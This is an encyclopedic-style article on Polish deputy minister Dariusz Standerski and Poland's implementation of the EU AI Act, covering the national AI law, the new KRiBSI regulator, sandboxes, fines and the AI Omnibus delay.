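# Dariusz Standerski and Poland's implementation of the EU AI Act

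## Standerski's post and what the EU AI Act requires of Poland

Dariusz Standerski is a Polish economist, lawyer and politician. Since December 2023 he has been secretary of state, a deputy minister rank, in Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji), where he oversees government policy on artificial intelligence. He works under Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski in Prime Minister Donald Tusk's government. The AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, came in during his time in office. It sets rules for AI systems and models according to the risk they pose. Poland's own law for enforcing it, the Act on AI Systems, dates from 3 July 2026.

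Standerski worked as an economist and drafted bills before joining the ministry. According to a 2025 speaker profile, Warsaw Security Forum's *Dariusz Standerski*, he holds a doctorate in economics and lectures at the University of Warsaw's Faculty of Economic Sciences. From 2015 to 2023 he was chief economist and a board member of the Kalecki Foundation, an economic think tank. For the last four of those years he was also head of legislation for the parliamentary club of the Left (Lewica). The profile credits him with more than 200 bills. Another conference biography, European Financial Congress' *Dariusz Standerski*, gives the same figure, but neither page lists the bills. He also co-wrote "Digital State. Strategy for Poland", a study that compares digital technology in Poland with the EU and the wider world and proposes goals for the country. He sits on the national board of the New Left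 (Nowa Lewica), also Gawkowski's party.

### What a secretary of state can decide

Standerski took office as secretary of state on 13 December 2023, according to *Dane osoby pełniącej funkcje publiczne*, his entry in the public register of office-holders kept by the Institute of National Remembrance (Instytut Pamięci Narodowej). Some event pages list him as an undersecretary of state, which is one rank lower. The confusion may arise because Polish newspapers call both ranks "wiceminister", or deputy minister. Interia Biznes' *Fałszywe reklamy pod lupą rządu. Brzoska stawia warunek* used that word for him on 20 November 2026.

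Under the Council of Ministers Act, in the text that Kancelaria Sejmu (the chancellery of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament) issued in March 2026, the prime minister appoints secretaries and undersecretaries of state at the minister's request and can dismiss them. The minister decides their duties. A secretary of state stands in for the minister to the extent the minister chooses, while an undersecretary does so only if the ministry has no secretary of state. If the minister's post falls vacant, the prime minister or another cabinet member takes it over. Secretaries of state must offer their resignations when the president accepts the government's resignation.

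Gawkowski divided the ministry's work in an order of 2 August 2024, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zarządzenie nr 23 Ministra Cyfryzacji w sprawie zakresu czynności Kierownictwa Ministerstwa Cyfryzacji* (2024). The ministry then had three secretaries of state and one undersecretary, and Standerski was first in line to deputise. He received four departments: research and innovation, legal affairs, projects and strategy, and digital transformation. Michał Gramatyka received telecommunications and data management, and Paweł Olszewski received cybersecurity.

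The order does not mention AI by name, but his later biographies do. Warsaw Security Forum lists his fields as AI, quantum technologies, EU digital policy, applications and internet governance. CYBERSEC Forum's 2026 profile, *Dariusz Standerski*, adds the chair of the government's Committee on Digitalisation, a working group on digital healthcare, the state's mObywatel mobile app and Poland's seat on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board.

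Much of his influence comes from moving documents through the government. Under the order, he signs letters in Gawkowski's place that send a draft law to other ministries, to public consultation, to the government's committees and finally to the cabinet. He is a member of the cabinet's Standing Committee, represents the minister on the Committee for European Affairs, and coordinates the ministry's replies to members of parliament. When Gawkowski is away, Standerski also coordinates the other deputies and signs legal acts for publication.

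Gawkowski kept several powers for himself. Only he can attend cabinet meetings for the ministry, ask the prime minister to appoint or remove someone, or change how the ministry allocates its budget. If two deputies disagree about who is responsible for something, he decides. He also supervises several bodies outside the ministry, including NASK, a state research institute for computer networks. The prime minister's regulation on the minister's remit, Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie Prezesa Rady Ministrów w sprawie szczegółowego zakresu działania Ministra Cyfryzacji* (2023), puts Gawkowski in charge of the ministry's part of the state budget.

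Once Standerski's work on a government bill is done, the cabinet therefore still has to adopt it, at a closed meeting where non-members may listen and give explanations only with the prime minister's permission. Parliament then has to pass it. So when Standerski names a date for a new law, he is predicting what the cabinet and parliament will do. In November 2026, for example, Interia Biznes reported him as saying that Poland would adopt rules against online fraud before the current parliamentary term ends. Rafał Brzoska, head of the parcel company InPost, had been pressing for action. Standerski can have such a bill written and can argue for it in committee, but he has no vote in cabinet on whether it goes to parliament.

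### Poland's seat on the AI Board

His European role has similar limits. The AI Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states. In *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a policy brief for the think tank interface, Króliński (2026) describes it as an advisory and coordinating body that helps states apply the AI Act consistently and issues opinions on matters such as technical standards. It does not investigate or fine companies. The European Commission provides the Board's secretariat through the AI Office, its department for AI, and lists ten meetings between September 2024 and November 2026.

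Standerski chaired the AI Board's third meeting on 24 March 2025, according to the European Commission's notice *Съветът по ИИ се свиква на третото си заседание* (2025). At the time, Poland held the six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, the body in which national governments negotiate EU law. Gawkowski's order had made Standerski coordinator of the ministry's programme and legislation for the presidency.

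The meeting opened with a comparison of how each country planned to enforce the act. The European Commission's minutes, *AI Board meeting* (2025), record worries about resources and about finding people with technical expertise. Members wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties, and several stressed that companies needed finished technical standards. Members also approved joint work on guidance for those who have to comply. The minutes don't attribute these views to named countries, because members agreed that anyone who wanted a position on record would have to ask for it. The minutes are therefore good evidence of what governments found difficult in early 2025, but they don't show what Standerski himself argued.

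### The AI Act's risk classes and timetable

The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), a briefing on the finished text, describes the AI Act as the world's first binding "horizontal" regulation of AI, meaning that it covers all sectors of the economy. The European Commission justifies the act mainly by the opacity of AI systems. It is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, so people it denies a job or a public benefit may struggle to show that they were treated unfairly. The Commission also holds that most AI systems pose little or no risk, so the act puts its heaviest duties on a minority of uses.

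The Council of the EU sets out four classes:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The act bans these uses outright. One is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour or character and treats those with low scores worse.
- **High risk.** Recruitment software belongs here. A company may sell it in the EU, but only if it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.
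- **Limited risk.** The usual example is a chatbot. The main duty is openness: people should know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters fall into this class, and the act adds practically nothing to the law that already covers them.

The act classifies AI by how it is used, so the same technology can fall into several classes. A language model raises few concerns under the act when it writes dialogue for a video game, but it becomes part of a high-risk system when it sifts job applications. Lawmakers therefore wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The duties in that chapter apply to the company that provides the model, whatever its customers later do with it. To demonstrate compliance, providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission and the AI Board judged adequate for that purpose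 in August 2025.

Supervision is split the same way. Króliński explains that the AI Office in Brussels has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems people encounter. If a Polish company builds a recruitment tool on an American company's language model, the Polish authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the tool rejects women more often than men because of the model, the two offices have to work together. Króliński notes that the act requires the national authority to cooperate with the AI Office, but as of March 2026 there was no clear guidance on how joint investigations or requests for information would work.

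The act's duties were to begin in stages. Standerski (2025) laid out the dates in a letter to the speaker of the Sejm on 28 September 2025.

| Date | What the original timetable provided for |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses begin, with a duty on organisations to see that their staff understand the AI they work with |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models, along with the rules on national authorities and most of those on penalties |
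| 2 August 2026 | Most other duties begin, including those for high-risk systems |

The EU later moved part of the last stage through the AI Omnibus, its 2026 amendment to the act.

### Why a directly applicable regulation needs a Polish law

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds people and companies everywhere in the EU without any national statute. An EU directive, by contrast, sets a goal that each country then writes into its own law. Two members of the Sejm, Dorota Marek and Joanna Frydrych, asked how the ministry meant to adapt Polish law to the act. Standerski replied by letter that the bans of February 2025 applied directly and needed no Polish legislation. For other parts of the act, he wrote, member states had to create a "legal framework enabling the effective application of the AI Act" (translated from Polish).

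The ban on social scoring, for example, has applied to companies in Warsaw since February 2025. But national law has to give officials the power to inspect those companies, authorize an office to fine them, and set out a procedure in which they can defend themselves. Until Poland had such a law, Standerski wrote, the ministry would coordinate the act's implementation and represent Poland in dealings with the Commission. Other governments therefore had a contact in Poland, but the ministry still lacked the powers of a regulator.

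The act requires each country to name market surveillance and notifying authorities. A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems on the market obey the rules, investigates breaches, handles complaints and imposes penalties. A notifying authority assesses, approves and monitors the independent bodies that audit certain high-risk systems. The draft that Standerski described to the Sejm gave market surveillance to a new regulator, the AI Commission (KRiBSI), and made the minister responsible for digital affairs the notifying authority. It also set procedures for inspections and fines, and let people complain about an AI system or report a serious incident involving one.

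Governments have wide freedom to choose who does this work. By early 2026, Króliński counted 19 countries that had chosen or proposed their authorities, and 17 of these had spread market surveillance across existing regulators, such as data protection offices and financial supervisors. France planned to involve 14 bodies, Ireland and Latvia 13 each, and Germany and Hungary two each. Lithuania gave the whole task to its communications regulator. Poland was the only one creating a new institution to do all of it.

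Most EU governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. In early 2026, only nine of the 27 countries had formally named theirs. Ten more, including Poland, had drafts or proposals, and eight had announced nothing. Poland's lateness was thus ordinary by EU standards, and the complaints about money and expertise at the March 2025 board meeting suggest that many governments had expected difficulty.

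Each country must also provide at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which firms test AI systems with a regulator's guidance and limited exposure to fines. For example, a firm unsure whether its new recruitment tool meets the high-risk requirements can agree a test plan with the authority, run the tool under supervision for a set period and correct any faults found. The regulator also sees how the technology works before customers depend on it.

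Standerski told the Sejm that firms in a sandbox could experiment before a product reaches the market "without the risk of breaking the law" (translated from Polish). This slightly overstates the protection. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the act, but it remains liable for any damage its tests do to other people. He also mentioned cost as an attraction, and under the Polish draft, micro, small and medium-sized firms would take part free of charge. The sandbox can be run by a body other than the one that polices the market. Ireland has assigned its own to a new National AI Office, which coordinates the country's 13 authorities and has no market surveillance powers.

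## The Polish law on AI systems and its new regulator, 2024 to 2026

Poland took more than two years to write its duties under the AI Act into national law. The Ministry of Digital Affairs began asking for opinions in April 2024, before the EU regulation entered into force. President Karol Nawrocki signed the Act on AI Systems on 24 July 2026, almost a year after the EU deadline for naming national authorities.

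| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2–23 April 2024 | The ministry holds a preliminary consultation with 50 participants |
| 16 October 2024 | It publishes a first draft, which draws over 2,000 comments from 110 parties |
| 10 February 2025 | It issues a second draft and opens a second consultation |
| 4 July 2025 | The government's Committee for European Affairs approves a further version |
| September 2025 and February 2026 | The ministry produces two more versions |
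| 11 June 2026 | The Sejm passes the bill |
| 25 June 2026 | The Senate, the upper house, adopts 25 amendments |
| 3 July 2026 | The Sejm settles the final text |
| 24 July 2026 | The president signs |

### Standerski's case for the bill, and the delay

Standerski argued for the law in two letters to the Sejm in September 2025. In the later one, dated 28 September, he set out the legal need for a national framework. He also presented the bill as help for companies, with research funding and a sandbox. He justified the repeated consultations by saying that the rules were new and technical and affected many organisations. He wrote that after the first round the ministry had simplified supervision and enforcement and changed the regulator's powers and membership. In its later memorandum to the Sejm, the government made the same legal case and added that the law would prepare Poland for future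 duties.

In the earlier letter, Standerski (2025) answered ten members who had asked, among other things, about Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had produced defamatory and hateful posts in July 2025. He said the ministry had written to Henna Virkkunen, a European commissioner, the day after the incident the members cited. It had asked her to add Grok to an existing case against the platform X under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. Poland still had no authority that could open a case under the AI Act.

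On 28 September he wrote in a reply that the government planned to adopt the bill and send it to parliament before the end of the third quarter, which had two days left. The cabinet took up the bill only after the February 2026 redraft, at least four months later than he had planned. Part of his reply was probably out of date when he signed it, because he described the bill's next stage in government as still to come, although he had already written on 7 September that the bill was with the cabinet's Standing Committee.

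Some of the delay probably came from a change in the regulator's administrative support, which would affect staffing and budgets. In September 2025 the bill still gave the regulator its own office (Biuro Komisji). When the cabinet was about to debate the bill in 2026, TVP Info reported that the minister's office would provide the support instead. Standerski's two letters predate this change and give no explanation.

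Parliament moved faster. Senat's *Uchwała w sprawie ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) lists the Senate's amendments and the reasons for them. Most corrected drafting errors such as wrong cross-references, but one changed the deadline for appointing the first chair. The Sejm's version gave the two chambers two months in total, so a late vote in the Sejm could have left the Senate no time to consider the candidate. The Senate proposed giving each chamber a month. A Sejm committee reviewed the amendments on 2 July, according to Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026), and the full chamber finished work on the law the next day.

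The law took effect in two main steps. Digital Policy Alert's *Poland* (2026) gives 11 August 2026 as the start date for most provisions that set up the regulator. The rules on opinions, inspections, complaints, settlements and fines followed in late October, three months after publication.

### How the AI Commission works

Under the final text, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the AI Commission has seven members: a chair, two deputies and four others. The competition and consumer office, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator choose those four. Ministries may send representatives, who can't vote.

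*Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Sejm, 2026), the version sent to the Senate, sets out the procedures in full, and the Senate's amendments left most of them unchanged. The Sejm appoints the AI Commission's chair for five years with the Senate's consent, which is assumed if the Senate doesn't vote within a month. Candidates need a master's degree, a substantial record in AI and at least three years in management at IT organisations. The Commission decides by simple majority with at least five members present, and the chair's vote breaks ties.

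A Social Council of 9 to 15 people advises the regulator. The AI Commission chooses the members from candidates nominated by bodies including the human rights commissioner, trade unions, business chambers, universities and civic groups. The Council's opinions don't bind the regulator, but the Council can ask for proceedings against a company.

The chair must pick the deputies from a shortlist drawn up by a five-person panel, which must include a member from the Social Council. But the first Council can't exist until the AI Commission chooses it. Until then, as the law is written, the Commission has only a chair and four outside members. It needs five members for a vote, so a single absence stops it from deciding anything.

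Before they act, companies can ask the AI Commission for an individual opinion on how the rules apply to them. An opinion costs 150 złoty, about €35. A firm that believes its CV-sorting software falls outside the high-risk class, for example, would describe the software, give its own legal view and wait up to 30 days for an answer, or 60 in a complicated case. If no answer comes in time, the firm gets its fee back and its own view becomes the official opinion.

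The regulator can correct a mistaken opinion later, but a firm that relied on it must not suffer for it. This protects companies from delays at the regulator, but a backlog could produce opinions that nobody there has examined. A backlog is a realistic worry because the law caps spending on the whole system at 9.3 million złoty in 2026 and 23.74 million in 2027.

After the bill's first reading, ZPF, an association of Polish financial companies, called for clear and proportionate supervision. It wanted the new rules to fit those that financial institutions already follow. The Act partly addresses this by letting the financial supervisor choose one of the new regulator's seven members and requiring the two bodies to exchange the information they need.

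### From a complaint to a fine

The AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If an employer installs software that scores workers' enthusiasm from their faces during video calls, a worker can complain to the AI Commission electronically, or on paper if that isn't possible. The complaint has to name or describe the system and explain why the worker thinks it breaks the law.

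The regulator can open proceedings based on the complaint or inspect the employer first. Inspections are normally remote and require at least seven days' notice. If the regulator has good reason to suspect harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, it can send inspectors to the premises and skip the notice period. They may demand documents, emails and access to computer systems, including data in another company's cloud. The employer then has 14 days to sign the inspection record or object to it. If the inspection finds faults, the regulator tells the employer to correct them, usually allowing at least 30 days.

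Formal proceedings may last up to six months. During them, the AI Commission can warn the employer to, for example, block the software and inform the staff. If it finds a breach, it orders the employer to undo the effects within 14 days and can impose a fine. The employer may appeal within a month to the competition and consumer court in Warsaw, and the appeal suspends payment. The worker cannot appeal, because only the company under investigation is a party to the case.

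The Polish law takes its maximum fines from the AI Act. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. In its proposal for the AI Omnibus, the European Commission kept those figures and sought to extend the rule for smaller firms to somewhat larger companies, which does not affect the two firms here.

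| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €1 billion | €10 million |
| 7% of turnover | €70 million | €700,000 |
| Fixed amount | €35 million | €35 million |
| Rule | The higher figure | The lower figure |
| Maximum fine | €70 million | €700,000 |
| Same fine after a settlement | €21–56 million | €210,000–560,000 |

Without the special rule, the small firm could face a fine of three and a half times its yearly turnover. Both amounts are maximums, and the regulator must consider factors such as the gravity and length of the breach before setting the fine.

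The last row reflects a Polish addition. A company that stops the breach and discloses everything relevant can negotiate a settlement, which cuts the fine by 20 to 70%. If it reports itself before any case begins, the cut is 30 to 90%. In extraordinary circumstances, a settlement can remove the penalty.

Settlements aren't available where the breach caused death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A violation of fundamental rights doesn't rule out a settlement, so the employer in this example could settle, even though the ban exists largely to protect workers' rights.

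### What the Polish sandbox offers

The regulator chooses firms for its sandbox through a competition. A project lasts six to twelve months, and the regulator limits how many people the project may affect. The final law kept free entry for small and medium-sized firms. Larger companies pay no more than four times the monthly minimum wage, and applicants without an office in the EU get only the places left over.

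Besides providing for guidance, the Polish Act lets the regulator approve a "departure" (translated from Polish) from many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on training data, technical documentation and conformity checks. It is unclear how much this adds to the AI Act's own protection from fines, since a Polish statute can't simply waive duties in an EU regulation.

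After finishing its project, a firm has 90 days to request a free individual opinion on the system it tested. The regulator must answer within 14 days, but the rule that treats the regulator's silence as agreement doesn't apply here.

### How independent the regulator is

Ten members of the Sejm asked whether Poland planned an independent institution to supervise AI. In his answer of 7 September 2025, Standerski called the AI Commission an "independent market surveillance authority" (translated from Polish). He supported this description by citing the Commission's membership and the election of its chair by parliament.

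The Act does protect the chair from political pressure in several ways. The Sejm can dismiss the chair only with the Senate's consent and only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction or a conflict of interest. The chair can't belong to a political party, and no one may serve more than two terms. The Act also declares all seven members independent in their work.

The staff are in a weaker position because the regulator's inspectors are employees of the ministry. The ministry also provides the regulator's offices, and the minister controls the part of the state budget that funds the regulator. If the chair dies or loses the post, the minister chooses which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor. Ministry staff count as independent when they work for the AI Commission, and they can't issue its decisions on breaches, but they collect much of the evidence for those decisions.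 When Standerski made his claim, the draft still provided for a separate office, so his description fitted that draft better than the law parliament passed.

The arrangement matters most when the ministry itself uses AI. In his letter of 28 September, Standerski described plans for an assistant for public officials based on PLLuM, the family of Polish language models that the ministry supports. If someone complained about such a tool, ministry employees could be inspecting their own employer's product.

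EU law may also pose a problem. For many high-risk uses in policing, migration and the courts, the AI Act requires supervision by a data protection authority or a body that meets the same standards of independence. Such a body must choose and direct its own staff, which is hard to reconcile with the Polish design. Poland's data protection office has no seat on the AI Commission. It gives opinions on personal data in the sandbox and sends one person to the panel that shortlists the deputies.

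The Sejm can remove a chair of the AI Commission for a conflict of interest only after a motion from the Social Council. The Commission selects the council's members, so the chair would have helped choose the people who decide whether to file that motion.

The appointment of the first chair strengthened these doubts. On 4 September 2026 the Sejm allowed its speaker or any 35 members to nominate a chair (Łozińska, *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?*, 2026). Nominations closed ten days later. On 10 September twenty-two civic groups asked the speakers of both chambers for a published list of candidates and a public hearing where each candidate would present a plan and answer questions (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI*, 2026).

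The day after the groups' appeal, the only candidate was Pamela Krzypkowska, then deputy director of the ministry's GovTech department, according to Łozińska's *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (2026). She appeared alone at the hearing in the Senate on 15 September, where civic groups questioned her about the regulator's independence, as Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) reported. Three days later the Sejm appointed her by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions.

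Krzypkowska had worked on PLLuM and the AI factories, two of Standerski's main projects. A photograph from October 2025, published with Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026), identifies her as then the ministry's director of research and innovation. Gawkowski had put that department under Standerski in a 2024 order. She has the technical experience the law requires, and the Act does not bar ministry officials from the post. However, she and staff from the ministry now supervise a policy area that she helped Standerski, her former superior, to run.

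### The first months

At the hearing, Krzypkowska called sandboxes a priority and said the first inspections would cover emotion assessment at work and apps that "undress" people in pictures. After her appointment, she added the labelling of deepfakes. She told Rzeczpospolita in *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) that people were already sending in complaints by 30 September. The Act's rules on complaints took effect about a month later.

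The AI Commission had held its first sitting by 2 November 2026. Its website, run by KRiBSI, offered online services for complaints and individual opinions, and recruitment for the Social Council had opened. The postal address on the site, ulica Królewska 27 in Warsaw, is also the ministry's. In July, *Rzeczpospolita* had expected that the regulator could start work in November (*Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm*, 2026), so the Commission was slightly ahead of that schedule.

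The sandbox was further behind. On 27 July Standerski had forecast that it would open in three to four months, between late October and late November. On 2 November the regulator's home page listed no sandbox competition among its news or services. A competition still required time for bids and a ranking, then a week for appeals and up to another week to decide them, so an opening by 27 November would have been very quick.

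Spain created an AI sandbox by royal decree in November 2023 and selected its first projects in 2025, so Poland's would not have been the first in the EU, although one description of the Polish scheme said it would be. Because Spain's decree predates the AI Act, Poland could at most claim to be early among the sandboxes set up under the finished regulation. The ministry's draft AI policy had a slower timetable. Standerski told the Sejm in September 2025 that it aimed for three sandboxes by 2028.

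He had also announced a separate law on high-risk systems, without giving a title or date, because the AI Act's rules for them were due to apply from August 2026. The Act on AI Systems doesn't mention a second law, and it already gives the AI Commission power to check compliance with the whole AI Act, including the high-risk rules. The AI Omnibus then postponed those rules, removing the deadline that had made a separate law urgent.

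## The EU dispute over delaying and simplifying the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU from January to June 2025. The country that holds the presidency chairs most meetings of national ministers and officials, sets their agendas and drafts compromise texts when governments disagree. Only the European Commission can propose EU laws, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*, so Poland had to persuade the Commission to propose any amendment it wanted to the AI Act.

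Standerski told journalists that his main digital priorities were implementing the AI Act and improving cooperation on cybersecurity rules, according to MLex's *AI Act, cybersecurity top Poland's priority list as Council of EU head*. The Council of the EU's *Overview of Presidency events in the field of telecommunications and digital* (2025) lists 23 digital events that Poland had organised by early June, including the March meeting of the AI Board and a workshop in Warsaw on security standards for AI.

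Poland also collected complaints about EU digital law. On 14 March, national officials discussed how the AI Act fits with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies training models want as much data as possible, but the GDPR requires them to use as little personal data as they can. On 10 April, the presidency held a roundtable on simplification with 13 industry associations and Commission officials.

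The Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), a note dated 2 June, reported the results to ministers. One of its many ideas was a "stop-the-clock" measure, which the EU had already used for sustainability rules, to delay parts of the AI Act if standards and other compliance tools weren't ready. The note presents this as a suggestion from stakeholders and offers it for further analysis. The only outside participants it names at the April roundtable are industry groups.

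### Standerski's case for a conditional delay

Standerski chaired the ministers' discussion in Luxembourg on 6 June, according to PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025). Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts* reported that he used the public session to promote stop-the-clock. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said for the first time that she would not rule out postponing parts of the act if standards and guidelines were late.

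Governments disagreed about how much to delay or simplify the Act. Czechia proposed a two-year delay, Germany was open to an extension, and Spain warned that simplification must not become deregulation, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (2025). According to PYMNTS, Standerski told Politico that a delay could be reasonable, but that a one-year pause would be pointless if nobody used it.

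He gave his fullest account five days later, in an interview for Bertuzzi's *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (2025). He opposed an unconditional pause. He thought the EU should delay the duties for high-risk systems only if the technical standards were missing, and those for general-purpose AI models only if the code of practice was missing. He said he wanted to amend the act, not return to the time before it existed.

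This position rests on the claim that it is unfair to impose duties on companies before they have the tools to meet them. That is only partly true, because the standards and the code are voluntary. A firm that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching requirement. Without one, the maker of a recruitment tool has to decide for itself what counts as adequate human oversight, then defend that choice to a regulator. The argument is strongest for small firms, which may struggle to do this, whereas large companies can pay lawyers to do it.

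The argument also matters only if the tools are late, which Standerski treated as a possibility. The standards were late and still weren't ready in 2026. The code had missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, and he asked how countries could introduce general-purpose AI without it. But the Commission published it on 10 July, which gave companies about three weeks to study the final text before the duties began, as planned, on 2 August.

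If the code had not been ready by August, there would have been no time to amend the law, because the Commission planned its proposal for the end of the year. Standerski therefore suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not take member states to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement the rules. This would have done little for the companies that provide the models, because the AI Office enforces their duties directly. It would mainly have protected governments, including Poland's, which was about to miss the deadline, falling on the same day, for naming its own authorities.

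The weakest part of the case is the assumption that people would use the extra time to finish the standards. Companies' own experts help to write them, and if the duties don't apply until the standards are ready, a company that dislikes the duties has a reason to work slowly. Standerski accepted that this needed "long discussions". He said some people feared that a conditional start date would never arrive, while others feared that a fixed delay of six months would change nothing. He didn't propose a final date after which the duties would apply anyway, which would have answered the first fear.

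Standerski considered consistency between countries more important than the timetable, and called 27 different ways of implementing the act "the worst-case scenario". Delaying the act would not prevent those differences. He proposed sandboxes run jointly by several countries' regulators and more money for the AI Office in the next EU budget. Poland's plan for a single new regulator added to the differences, because most governments preferred to divide the work among existing bodies.

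### How the AI Omnibus changed the timetable

The Commission initially kept to its dates, even though companies including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral AI had asked for two more years in an open letter, IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported. In September 2025, Poland proposed a milder change in an informal paper to other governments. The high-risk duties would start on time, but authorities would be unable to impose fines for the first six to twelve months, according to CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*.

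Under that plan, a regulator could still have inspected a bank's faulty credit-scoring system during the grace period. The threat of a later fine would have kept some pressure on the bank, unlike a full postponement. The paper also asked for clearer guidance and more sandboxes, which answered Standerski's objection to a delay in which nothing was done. But the plan relied on national enforcement powers that Poland had not yet given to any authority.

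Denmark, which held the next presidency, kept pushing for a pause. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called a stop-the-clock delay legitimate in October, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. On 19 November the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, under which the high-risk duties would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary tools existed, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

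This was close to what Standerski had asked for in June, but it added the final date his request had lacked. Other governments objected that the mechanism lacked clear criteria and predictability and gave national authorities too small a role, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* (2025).

Businesses in Poland raised the same objection when the ministry consulted them. Meta, the Polish Chamber of Commerce and others wanted one fixed date so that they could plan, according to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Podsumowanie wyników konsultacji*, the ministry's summary of 13 submissions. A note beside this point lists Estonia as opposed and Poland as "sceptical" (translated from Polish). The note's placement suggests that it refers to the conditional dates. If so, Poland had come to doubt the kind of delay that Standerski had recommended.

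Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. This gives companies certainty, but if the standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties will begin without them.

The AI Omnibus entered into force only six days before most of the AI Act's high-risk duties would have started. Twelve hours of talks on 28 and 29 April 2026 ended without a deal, as IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reported. The negotiators agreed in May, Parliament voted on 16 June, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

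| Rule | Original date | Date after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
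| The same marking, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Two sets of rules therefore began to apply on 2 December 2026, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported. Companies with older image, audio, video and text generators now have to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The bans cover apps built to "undress" people. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, they also cover a general image generator if its maker could reasonably foresee that users would repeatedly get such pictures from it and has not put adequate safeguards in place. In Poland, the bans give the AI Commission an explicit rule to enforce in the inspections of "undressing" apps that Krzypkowska announced in September.

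### Standerski's verdict and PISM's criticism

Standerski welcomed the deal in a May 2026 interview with Rzeczpospolita, *Wiceminister cyfryzacji* (2026), saying Poland was "pleased with this agreement" (translated from Polish). Although the deal's official purpose was simplification, he called it mainly a delay with a few new rules added. He supported the new bans as necessary but said they weren't simplifications either.

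Standerski still mainly argued that companies couldn't fully comply without technical rules and guidance. He blamed the European Commission for not issuing the promised standards, which was slightly unfair because separate European standards bodies draft them. The Commission is, however, responsible for its own guidelines.

Standerski was more critical of how EU laws overlap. The AI Omnibus exempts some machinery from parts of the AI Act to avoid duplicate duties. He said that Polish law has clear rules for conflicts between laws, such as giving a specific law priority over a general one, but that EU law doesn't work this way. The Polish presidency's note had likewise asked the EU to publish guidance on which of its laws take priority.

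The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), a state-funded think tank in Warsaw, judged the package much more harshly. PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* argues that the EU gave in to pressure from the United States and American technology companies. It names Poland and Denmark among the governments that favour deregulation. It also objects that the EU rewrote the act without a full impact assessment and before the main provisions had begun to apply.

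PISM objects to changes in the rules as well as the dates. It says providers of high-risk systems originally had to keep them free of bias but now only have to take steps to limit it. A duty to ensure that staff understand AI became a commitment to promote such knowledge. All developers, not just providers of high-risk systems, may now use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnic origin, to look for bias in their systems.

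The most serious criticism for Standerski is that the delay hurts the European firms it was supposed to help. PISM argues that companies that prepared early lost the advantage they had paid for, while the biggest American providers gained most. The first point is plausible, because a firm that spent money on documentation for August 2026 now competes for another 16 months with rivals that spent nothing. PISM gives no figures for the second point, and Airbus and Mistral AI called for a longer delay, which shows that some large European companies wanted one too.

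PISM accepts that the standards were late and that this endangered the high-risk rules, but it doesn't explain how firms should have complied in August 2026 without the standards. Its criticism of the permanent changes to bias and training duties is therefore more convincing than its criticism of the delay, which is the part Standerski defended most.

### The Digital Omnibus and digital wallets

The Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal from the same day in November 2025, would change EU rules on personal data, cookies, data sharing and cyber incident reporting. Businesses in the ministry's consultation were disappointed that it did not go further. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, said it would weaken privacy without evidence that the changes were needed.

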